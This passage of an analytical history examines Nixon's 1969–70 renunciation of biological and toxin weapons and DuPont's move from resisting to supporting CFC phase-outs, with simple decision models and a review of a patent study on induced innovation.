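The second premise was that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The invented state described earlier would join a treaty only if it put the chance of cheating, c, below one third. If nuclear weapons deter a cheating rival from using its biological weapons, being cheated harms the state much less. Suppose that outcome is worth 45 instead of 10. The treaty is then worth 70 − 25c, and joining beats an open race, worth 50, as long as c is below 80 percent. Suppose also that the expense and foreign criticism of keeping the weapons reduce the value of an open race by 10, to 40. The state should then give up the weapons even if it is certain that its rival will keep them.

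Wheeler had a reasonable objection to this premise. Without biological weapons, the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons. A nuclear response might start a nuclear war, so the threat of one may not be believable. But a small stock of slow-acting germs would hardly have been a better response. No retaliatory weapon deters an attacker who expects to remain unknown, and the staff noted that the United States might never find out who had carried out a clandestine attack.

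The third premise was that the programme left the United States worse off, because each technical success would eventually help other countries more. Meselson argued that American research was pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states could copy, a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States had a large lead in expensive weapons and would lose by making mass killing affordable.

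A state can have little use for a weapon and still reasonably worry that others will want it, because a weapon's usefulness depends on what else a state has. Biological weapons add little for a nuclear power, which can already threaten cities, but a state without nuclear weapons might gain a great deal from them and care less about delay or unpredictability.

The third premise's influence on Nixon is uncertain. The staff summary included points that supported it: the agents were relatively inexpensive, a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, and virtually any industrial nation could make them. But the staff did not argue that American research would spread the weapons. That argument is also missing from the decision paper that Kissinger gave Nixon and from the minutes of the 18 November meeting. Nixon and Kissinger may have heard it in conversation, but the case in the surviving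 papers rests mainly on the first two premises and on the political disadvantages of keeping the weapons.

### Did the weapons work?

Secret field trials complicate the first premise. In 1965, near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, military jets sprayed live agents upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, discusses the trials in *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. On this account, the programme had finally succeeded after 25 years when Nixon ended it. The trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a very large scale, so renouncing them as militarily worthless sent the world a misleading message.

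The trials weaken the claim that the weapons were unreliable, at least over open sea in suitable weather, but they do little to counter the claim that the weapons were slow. Brucellosis, the disease that was supposed to halt a Soviet invasion, commonly takes weeks to produce symptoms, by which time the invading army might have reached its objectives. Officials in 1969 did not think the weapons were weak, and Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". They judged that killing civilians slowly, on a scale nobody could predict, served no purpose that the United States could not achieve with other weapons.

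Historians still disagree about Nixon's motives, and neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Tucker's review gives weight to the Vietnam War, because hundreds of thousands of people had marched against it in Washington ten days before the announcement and a gesture of peace was politically attractive. Wampler likewise describes an urgent need to answer public criticism. He quotes the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, which records the president boasting that his predecessor could not have achieved it and that it gave "our house liberals something to think about".

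Mauroni emphasises a different motive, which was to protect chemical weapons by giving up biological ones. The minutes support him. Laird complained that opponents of biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and warned that the United States was close to losing its chemical capability. The day before, he had told Kissinger by telephone that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone".

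These accounts are compatible. Public anger and the war explain why the government acted only in 1969, although the military case against the weapons had been available for years. They explain less well why it chose to give up biological weapons in particular, since the dead sheep, the tear gas and the sea dumping had all involved chemicals.

### Why the chemical weapons stayed

The same president decided what to do with several kinds of weapon on the same day, after a single review, so the case is an unusually good test of whether a weapon's value to its owner affects the owner's willingness to give it up.

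| Weapon | Use that officials saw for it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None that was clear | Renounce all use, destroy the stocks |
| Incapacitating chemicals | Little at present, since the existing agent was unreliable | Renounce first use |
| Lethal chemicals | Deterring a Soviet chemical attack or replying in kind | Reaffirm no first use, keep a stockpile |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Regular use in Vietnam | No renunciation |

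The restrictions were weaker where the perceived usefulness was greater. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. Nerve agents act quickly and can be aimed at a battlefield. Officials generally agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than their own. Masks and heavy protective clothing slow down soldiers under chemical attack, and a reply in kind forces the attacker to wear them too. Wheeler added that nobody had ever started using chemical weapons against a country that also had them.

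Even so, officials disagreed about this value. The National Security Council's staff doubted that a war in Europe would stay at a chemical stage without becoming nuclear, and some officials argued that tactical nuclear weapons made lethal chemicals unnecessary as well. Nearly the same argument had prevailed against biological weapons. In this case, however, the Joint Chiefs and Laird both believed in the weapons, and the Soviet stockpile gave them a specific opponent to deter. A weapon's value to its owner can therefore depend heavily on whether a rival has it, which makes it hard for either side to give it up first.

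Biological weapons were also the most frightening items on the list, so revulsion might have produced the same ranking. But revulsion alone would not explain why officials insisted on keeping lethal chemicals yet were willing to renounce first use of incapacitating ones, which supporters considered more humane.

Laird's attempt to protect chemical weapons only partly succeeded. Mauroni writes that Congress failed to keep chemical and biological weapons separate, which severely hampered plans to modernise the chemical arsenal. President Ronald Reagan later persuaded Congress to resume production of chemical weapons, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, ended the programme in anticipation of a treaty banning them worldwide.

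### Toxins

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. They come from living organisms but do not reproduce or spread from person to person, so officials could classify them as biological or chemical weapons. Calling them chemicals would have allowed the Army to keep them. On 31 December 1969 Kissinger ordered another study.

In December a member of Kissinger's staff had reported that the Joint Chiefs considered only one of the toxins, an incapacitant, worth further research. At a meeting on 29 January 1970 the Chiefs' representative, Admiral Frank Vannoy, nevertheless argued for keeping the option open. He said that the services had paid very little attention to toxins, which "may prove to be the best thing we have". Vincent McRae of the White House science office replied that botulinum was a poor weapon because a vaccine and masks gave good protection. Kissinger observed that an enemy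 who used toxins first would presumably have masks, which would make toxins a poor choice for retaliation.

Laird's department proposed a compromise that would have left open the option of producing toxins by chemical synthesis, which American scientists could not yet do. Nixon rejected it, and in February 1970 he renounced toxin weapons however they were made and limited military research on them to defence. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, attributes the decision to Meselson alone. He had written a paper for Kissinger in January called *What Policy for Toxins?*, and his influence is more plausible here than in the November decision, because the agencies were divided. But Nixon also had a political reason to go further, since keeping a poison made from bacteria would have made his November promise look deceptive.

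The February concession was harder for the Joint Chiefs than the November one. They had studied the weapons they gave up in November for decades and found them inadequate, but nobody knew the value of the weapon they lost in February, and they objected until the end.

### What became of the laboratories

Nixon and Laird discussed what would happen to the scientists before they made the decision public. Laird pointed out that civilian health agencies already ran programmes on communicable diseases where the researchers could do good work. Nixon suggested moving some programmes to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare while still getting the information the military needed, and said, "That relaxes the scientists."

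By late January 1970 Fort Detrick had cut its research programme by about a third and its staff by about 15 percent. That July Laird reported plans to halve the biological research budget to $10 million and transfer the Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. Pine Bluff's biological plant became the National Center for Toxicological Research, and much of Detrick became a cancer research centre. The Army kept a medical institute at Detrick for defensive work. Much of what the programme's employees stood to lose was a job, a laboratory and a speciality. Microbiologists could use their skills elsewhere, so the government could reduce these losses fairly cheaply.

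Nixon's order to destroy the stocks was not fully carried out. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly kept a small collection of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax.

### A treaty without inspections

In the summer of 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning the production and possession of biological weapons and leaving chemical weapons for later. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both kinds together. The United States had biological weapons of its own, and the National Security Council's staff advised that it could support the British draft only if its programme became purely defensive. Nixon endorsed the draft's principles in the same statement in which he renounced the weapons.

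His decision removed one obstacle, and the other disappeared in March 1971, when the Soviet government agreed to treat biological weapons separately. The two powers then presented identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. There would have been no treaty without the American renunciation, though it did not force the Soviet government to agree.

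The British draft had no routine inspections either. It relied on United Nations bodies to investigate complaints, and the final treaty weakened this by sending complaints to the Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. The reason was partly technical, because the convention allows scientists to keep dangerous organisms for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal depends largely on what its staff intend. When Kissinger asked whether a rival could distinguish a defensive toxin programme from a full one, Vannoy replied that it could not without fairly full inspection. McRae thought that only equipment such as spray tanks might reveal an offensive programme.

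Because biological weapons had little value to their owners, inspections also seemed less necessary. Nixon said the United States would not be left vulnerable to a country that ignored the restraints. If nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack, a country that cheated would gain little, and American negotiators had no strong reason to hold up the treaty over verification. Some officials objected, mainly because accepting one unverifiable agreement might weaken their demands for inspection in other negotiations. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme.

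By 2001 other governments had negotiated a protocol that would have added monitoring, and the administration of George W. Bush refused to sign it. Wampler recounts that officials doubted the protocol could detect violations and feared it would expose defensive research and companies' confidential information. The United States had lost little by giving up the weapons, but inspections would have reached laboratories that the military and the drug industry valued.

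## A leading producer changes sides: DuPont and CFCs, 1974 to 1988

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for twelve years after scientists linked the chemicals to ozone loss. In September 1986 it supported a worldwide limit, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making them. DuPont accepted limits before most of its competitors and while it was still selling CFCs at a profit, whereas Boeing never gave in and the Joint Chiefs hardly wanted their biological weapons.

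Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. By 1988 DuPont was selling about $600 million worth a year, roughly a quarter of the world's supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. It had about half of the American market. But CFCs were a small business for DuPont. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts them at 2 percent of the company's revenue in 1987, with below-average profit margins.

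### A public pledge and a consumer revolt

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone to block ultraviolet radiation, more people would get skin cancer. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, but nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

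In 1972, before Molina and Rowland published, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss where CFCs went, and 19 companies set up a research programme that eventually spent at least $20 million (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). After 1974 DuPont cited the unfinished research when it asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years. A spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

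In return, DuPont promised in a New York Times advertisement of 30 June 1975 to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It made a similar promise to Congress. *Du Pont*, a paper by critics of the company, notes that two weeks after the advertisement a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a load of rubbish". The pledge committed DuPont to little at the time because the company had not defined "reputable evidence" and could judge for itself whether any had appeared.

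Consumers and some of DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs before the evidence was conclusive. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest manufacturer of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Johnson Wax switched to hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper, and advertised the change. Other brands followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, almost every American company had switched.

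### Thin profits and a weaker threat

The loss of the aerosol market left American producers with more factories than they needed. DuPont gave large customers substantial discounts, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont's CFC business earned about 1.6 percent of sales after tax in the late 1970s and about 3 percent in the early 1980s. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols because most of their governments had rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. DuPont had learned that a rule that applied only in the United States could weaken its position against foreign competitors for years.

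In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that the world would lose 16 percent of its ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits on CFCs to other uses and eventually banning the chemicals. DuPont helped organise producers and the companies that used their CFCs into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan.

The Alliance soon had little regulation to fight. By 1984 the Academy had cut its estimate of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, the Reagan administration did not want to regulate, and public interest had faded. DuPont stopped paying for research into alternatives and tried to become the lowest-cost American producer of CFCs. The chance that a restriction would come anyway (q in the decision rule) had fallen, and the company behaved as if it expected to stay in the business.

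One legal threat remained from 1980, when the EPA formally found that CFCs endangered health and the environment. The Clean Air Act required the agency to act on such a finding, and in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued it for failing to do so. NRDC's *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*, by the lawyer who brought the case, describes his surprise when the EPA offered to negotiate. A few career officials there were alarmed about the ozone layer and wanted to act. The settlement set a timetable for studying the risk and, as NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts, required the EPA to make a decision about domestic CFC production. The Alliance took the suit seriously enough to go to court for a part in the negotiations.

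### From the ozone hole to the treaty, 1985 to 1987

In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. CFC production was growing again, because sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. Producers expected output to rise by several percent a year indefinitely.

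In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, studied the effects of this growth using models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. They found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials meanwhile said that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont's internal assessment recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

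DuPont prepared its American allies for its change of position. It worked through the Alliance to win over the companies that used CFCs, and it waited for the Alliance to announce a new position before revealing its own. In a statement sent out with a letter of 26 September 1986, DuPont called for a protocol to limit worldwide emissions under the United Nations' 1985 ozone convention. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but it argued that scientists could not say how much growth in emissions was safe and might need decades to find out.

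Two other passages of DuPont's statement would matter in the negotiations. The company asked that any further American regulation be consistent with international agreements, because control measures raised "significant trade and economic equity questions". It also estimated that producers could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years if they had the necessary incentives. That December, Richard Barnett of the Alliance argued for international action in "The Need for a Global Solution", an article in the regulator's magazine, EPA Journal (1986).

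DuPont had asked for a limit on growth, but the negotiators soon went further. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end production within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required developed countries to halve their output of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. DuPont supported it once American officials could assure the company that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. When the EPA proposed rules to implement the treaty that December, the Alliance praised the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

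### Why European producers held out longer

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France had the same scientific papers as DuPont, but they resisted restrictions for longer. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The European producers suspected that DuPont wanted a rule so it could exploit a technical breakthrough it had made.

European CFC producers had more to lose from a limit than DuPont did. In 1987, aerosols such as hairspray and deodorant still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage the chemicals do, and Europe had continued using CFCs in them almost without restriction. American experience suggested that spray makers would respond to a limit by switching to cheap hydrocarbons, so CFC producers would lose sales without selling a replacement. DuPont had already lost aerosol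 sales this way in the United States in the 1970s.

European producers also faced no equivalent of the NRDC lawsuit. To illustrate how much this matters, the table gives invented annual profits, in millions of dollars, for an American and a European producer under three outcomes.

| Outcome | American producer | European producer |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 20 | 40 |
| A rule in the United States only | 5 | 45 |
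| A worldwide rule | 15 | 25 |

Let q be the chance that the United States acts alone if no treaty is signed. Without a treaty, the American producer can expect 20 − 15q, so it prefers a worldwide rule, worth 15 to it, when q is above one third. The European producer can expect 40 + 5q without a treaty, which is always more than the 25 it would get under a worldwide rule. As US action alone becomes more likely, the American producer becomes more willing to accept a treaty and the European producer less willing, because the European producer would gain customers abroad if its American rival had to cut back.

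In an industry like this, the same rule would affect some firms more than others. A government can use this split by offering the firms it threatens a rule that also binds their rivals. But the EPA was reluctant to carry out its threat. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, said that other countries might stay out of the treaty if the United States imposed limits independently. That worry weakened the threat, and the lawsuit probably helped by making it harder for the EPA to do nothing.

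### Twenty days in March 1988

Five months after the treaty was signed, three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, wrote to DuPont challenging it to keep the promise it had made in the 1970s. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* dates their letter to 22 February 1988. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, repeating the pledge but writing that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

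On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by between 1.7 and 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted losses on this scale only in the distant future. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators that the company would make "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs.

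He gave no date, and DuPont later spoke of the turn of the century. The company now said the treaty it had supported six months earlier was too weak. According to its own analysis, the rate of ozone destruction could more than double over the next century even if governments brought the cuts forward by five years.

According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's vice-president for external affairs also told colleagues that other producers would publicly withdraw from the business if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the credit. This time the company acted alone. Many of its allies among CFC users owned expensive equipment that ran on the chemicals and worried about future supplies. DuPont said the senators' letter had not affected its decision. But when its officials toured the Senate that day to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated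 the letter.

### Still in production in 1995

DuPont continued to make CFCs for years after the announcement, and at the 1990 treaty talks it still doubted that it could finish phasing them out by 1997. Other companies moved faster. Hoechst, the largest German producer, supported an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and four months later set itself a target of 1995. It stopped in 1994, before any other producer.

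In 1991 DuPont's executives reversed themselves again and encouraged the EPA to speed up the phaseout. President George H. W. Bush later announced that American production of CFCs would end by the end of 1995, and DuPont planned to stop a year earlier. American carmakers objected because 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and the industry was only starting to introduce a replacement. Falkner writes that the US government, afraid of angering drivers, asked DuPont to continue for another year, which embarrassed both.

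Critics said DuPont had broken its 1975 pledge to stop production if the chemicals proved harmful. The extra year is weak evidence against the company, because the government had asked for it and DuPont had already cut production for sale by about three quarters since 1986. The company's promise in an April 1992 newspaper advertisement, quoted in *Du Pont*, is harder to defend. It undertook to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible only in the "US and other developed countries", although all countries share the same ozone layer.

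### Four explanations

DuPont attributed its decisions to science. Glas, then head of the company's CFC division, maintained in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that its position had evolved with the best available information. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Haas (1992) also gives science a leading role, arguing in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both DuPont and the US government, and that other governments and firms then had to respond to the change.

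The dates in March 1988 support this explanation. The treaty, the old pledge and the senators' letter all predated Heckert's refusal on 4 March, and the main new development between then and 24 March was the panel's report. But in 1987 scientists flying over Antarctica had found strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there, and DuPont had not changed its position. McFarland sat on the panel, so he presumably had some idea of its findings when Heckert signed the refusal. Falkner adds that the report neither settled the science nor required any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the treaty as a reasonable compromise, as most users of CFCs did.

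Scientific findings explain less of DuPont's change of position in 1986. In its September statement, DuPont wrote that measurements showed no persistent change in total ozone over 20 years, and that models predicted no significant change for at least several decades. The ozone hole had alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet established its cause. The biggest change in the company's own analysis was the forecast for CFC production, which was growing again.

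Fear of US-only rules better explains DuPont's position in 1986. The company had lost part of the world market because of such a rule in the 1970s, and a lawsuit had put the EPA on a timetable. Steed and Fay expected strict domestic regulation, and DuPont's request for a worldwide limit closely matched that concern. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". This explanation also accounts for the resistance of ICI and Atochem, which faced no comparable threat. American producers had wanted any limits to be international since 1980, but the alternative at that time had been no rules at all. By 1986 they thought it was stricter American rules.

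Domestic pressure probably contributed in 1988 too. Congress was considering a bill stricter than the treaty, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials expected the panel's findings to bring tighter deadlines. New evidence can therefore influence a company by persuading its managers that the product is harmful or that legislators will act. The dates don't show how much each effect mattered, because both would have followed the same report within days.

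The most common cynical explanation is that DuPont wanted to profit from new chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute much of the company's change of position to this motive, since DuPont expected replacements to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with fewer competitors. Glas spoke of "tremendous market potential" in a business that governments were about to end through regulation. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, quotes the division's head describing a "billion-pound market" in 1988.

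Such remarks show that DuPont saw an opportunity by 1988, but they do not establish that this opportunity caused its change of position in 1986. The company had known for years that only regulation could create a market for more expensive replacements, yet it opposed regulation in the early 1980s. European producers had similar long-term prospects in the new chemicals and still resisted. The replacements also had a real chance of failing. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988 that DuPont's main candidate for refrigerators faced at least five years of safety tests, and that a promising solvent had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

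Falkner thinks the producers never found a win-win solution. They lost a profitable niche, spent heavily on replacements and lost customers in the spray and electronics industries. Congress also taxed CFCs from 1989, which took some of the extra profit that scarcity would have brought. The market for replacements probably made consent easier for DuPont without being the reason for it.

The remaining theory is that DuPont wanted to get rid of CFCs because its patents had expired. *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations, as saying in 1990 that the industry had supported a phase-out of chemicals "no longer protected by patents" so that it could sell more profitable ones. Andersen and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which producers invented the ozone problem for this purpose. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe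 that patents did not influence the decision.

Here the dates support DuPont, since patent expiry explains almost nothing about why it acted in 1986 in particular. General Motors had patented CFCs around 1930, and the original patents ran out in the 1940s. A company that wanted to escape competition from unpatented CFCs could have done so at any time in the next forty years. The lack of patents did help to keep margins low after the aerosol market collapsed, which reduced what DuPont would lose by leaving.

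INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a teaching case for business students, asks why the company did not turn to science, innovation and cooperation with government in the early 1970s. A likely reason is that it had much more to lose then. In 1974 CFCs were a growing business in which DuPont's size gave it a large cost advantage, the hypothesis was untested, and no regulator had shown that it would act. By 1986 profits were poor and the threat of regulation was credible. Fear of American rules best explains the company's decision that year, and the panel's report best explains the timing of its next one.

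### What made DuPont a leader

A defecting leader is a leading firm or state that breaks with its peers and backs a restriction they oppose. DuPont's defection mattered partly because it supplied half the US market for CFCs, so anyone who bought them there had to plan for DuPont no longer selling them. A small producer could have left the market with little effect, since its customers would have bought from someone else.

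Johnson Wax was only the fifth-largest manufacturer of aerosol sprays, but its defection in 1975 helped to transform the American market. It had a working alternative to show competitors who claimed that they needed CFCs. DuPont had to rely more on its reputation. When it estimated in 1986 that alternatives could be ready in about five years, governments had reason to believe it, because the company knew the chemistry and had previously stressed the difficulties. The same estimate from an environmental group would have convinced far fewer people. Thomas called DuPont's 1988 announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available.

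A leader must also be able to break the industry's common front, so that governments can no longer cite a united industry as a reason to wait. In 1986 DuPont moved together with the Alliance in the United States, so Falkner's claim that it destroyed the industry's united front single-handedly that year seems too strong there. The claim fits the international industry better, although European producers did not immediately follow. The break in 1988 was sharper, and Falkner argues that it made room for much tougher rules. Hoechst changed sides nine months later, under pressure from Greenpeace and a German parliamentary commission, and its change helped the German government push the European Community towards a phase-out. ICI was less impressed by the 1988 announcement. One of its managers said it had been clear for some time that eventually "there won't be any fully halogenated CFCs around".

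DuPont could also have survived easily if the replacements had failed, because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. So could Hoechst, where the share was about 0.5 percent. A firm that made nothing but CFCs, even one with the same market share and technical reputation, would have depended for its survival on chemicals that had not yet passed their safety tests.

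## Substitutes: available beforehand or called forth by the rule

When DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFCs in September 1986, it had no substitutes ready to sell for refrigerators or car air conditioners. Popular accounts often assume otherwise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives", and in 2002 the New York Times attributed the Montreal Protocol's success largely to substitutes that "were readily available". Dugoua (2023) quotes both claims in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* and tests them against patent records. If the claims are right, a government that wants an industry's consent should probably wait until a replacement exists. But if the rule prompted the replacements, waiting could be a mistake, because they might never come.

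### Four degrees of availability

People who call a substitute available may mean one of four things. Chemists may know of it but not have shown that it does the job. It may have passed tests of safety and performance in a particular use. Manufacturers may be making it at scale. Or it may sell without a rule against the hazardous product, because it is at least as cheap or as good as that product. Engineers grade new technologies on a finer scale of "technology readiness levels". Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, recommend matching policies to a technology's maturity.

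Whether CFCs had a substitute depended on the use.

| Year | Spray cans | Refrigerators and car air conditioners | Cleaning electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Hydrocarbons sell without a rule | Chemists know candidates | No replacement that the industry accepts |
| 1986 | No change | Chemists know candidates, and DuPont restarts research | No replacement that the industry accepts |
| 1988 | No change, though most European makers still use CFCs | HFC-134a is in safety tests | A first alternative works |
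| 1993 | European makers have switched too | Producers make HFC-134a at scale, but it needs the rule to sell | Alternatives are in wide use |

Chemists looking for substitute refrigerants knew early that they wanted molecules similar to CFCs but with less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Inventors had patented compounds of these kinds in the 1930s. In 1980 DuPont published findings that a number of alternatives met its environmental criteria and had suitable physical properties.

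Companies still had most of the work to do. They had to find out how toxic each compound was, how to make it cheaply in bulk and what changes it would require in existing equipment. A few compounds were further along. Manufacturers already produced HCFC-22 on a large scale for uses that included home air conditioners, so the popular account is partly true. But Dugoua notes that its toxicity severely limited its other uses outside foams.

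DuPont was relying on HFC-134a for refrigerators and cars, but in 1988 the compound still faced years of safety tests. Thirteen CFC producers pooled their toxicity and environmental testing in two joint programmes, while competing to develop manufacturing processes. The trade press expected commercial production in 1993, but in 1989 DuPont announced that it would start by the end of 1990. Its 1986 estimate that this would take roughly five years, given the right incentives, was therefore about right. American carmakers, however, did not plan to begin fitting HFC-134a systems until 1994.

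For the uses that mattered most to it in 1986, DuPont knew which compounds to work on and expected some of them to succeed, but it did not yet have a product. The company therefore can't have changed its position because it already had substitutes for those uses.

### What DuPont spent

Falkner reports that DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, restarted the programme in 1986, and committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. The manufacturers' joint programme, which cost at least $20 million according to Andersen and colleagues, instead paid outside scientists to study the atmosphere, and their findings might have cleared CFCs of blame.

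If DuPont spread the $70 million evenly over five years, it spent about $14 million a year, so the 1989 budget was roughly three times as large before allowing for inflation. Work almost stopped between the two efforts. Manufacturers ended their programmes around 1981, when they estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. Although the chemistry had not become any harder, spending fell when the threat of regulation faded and rose when it returned. The first increase came a year before governments signed the treaty, so an expected rule was apparently enough to restart research at DuPont, though the largest budgets came after the signing.

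### Why users would pay several times as much

Estimates of what the replacements would cost varied by date and compound. In 1981 they ranged from two to five times the cost of CFCs. In 1987 a team of experts from five countries, assembled by the EPA, estimated three to five times, and DuPont expected to charge five to ten times as much. No refrigerator maker would voluntarily pay that much for a chemical that cooled no better.

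But CFCs were so cheap that a substitute could cost many times as much and still be inexpensive. Andersen and colleagues put the price of CFCs at $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram. If a $500 refrigerator holds a quarter of a kilogram of refrigerant, the CFC costs about 38 cents at $1.50 per kilogram. A replacement at ten times the price would cost $3.75, adding less than 1 percent to the price of the refrigerator. Foam insulation would add more, but a manufacturer could pass on costs of this size if its competitors had to pay them too. Electronics companies had even less reason to care about the price of a solvent, since cleaning accounted for a small fraction of the value of their products.

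A cap on production also narrows the price gap between CFCs and their substitutes, because scarcity makes CFCs more expensive. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that holding output at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000 percent, depending on the compound. Scarcity also helped producers pay for research. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, from August 1988, reports an EPA projection that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion in profits from the treaty and the shortages that followed. DuPont said it would spend most of its share on alternatives.

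CFC users worried more about performance and equipment than about the price per kilogram. No substitute yet matched the efficiency and durability of CFCs. Appliance makers already had to redesign about 59 percent of their 1988 models to meet the 1990 energy standards, and they had expected better CFC foam to help. An air-conditioning trade association feared that equipment already in service would become useless if CFC production stopped by 2000.

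### Dugoua's patent study

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued that the treaty had moved industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. Dugoua points out that his only evidence was newspaper and trade-magazine articles. Her study, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Review of Economics and Statistics, 2025), was the first to measure the effect.

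Dugoua searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the names of 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Few documents mentioned them before 1987, but many did afterwards. Because research of all kinds might have grown in those years, she compared these molecules with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She left out three pollutants that companies had proposed as CFC substitutes.

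Her main method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (pollutants after 1987 − pollutants before)

Dugoua used the pollutants to estimate what would have happened to the substitutes without the treaty. She chose the 28 pollutants whose patent and article counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987. She also used software that sorts documents by vocabulary to allow for differences in what the patents and articles were about.

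Her alternative method, a synthetic control, treats all 14 substitutes as a single unit. It compares them with an average of pollutants, weighted to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. Both methods stop at 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles, because rules on the pollutants could have distorted the comparison in later years.

| Method | Extra patents per year | Extra articles per year |
|---|---|---|
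| Difference-in-differences, for each molecule | 21 (almost 400%) | 13 (576%) |
| Synthetic control, for all 14 together | 84 (135%) | 49 (177%) |

The estimates differ so much partly because nearly 40 percent of the patents name more than one of the substitutes, and the first method counts such a patent once for every molecule it names. Multiplying 21 by 14 gives 294 extra patents a year, but many of these are the same patent counted again. The synthetic control counts each document once, so its figures are a safer guide to how much research grew. They still show that patenting more than doubled.

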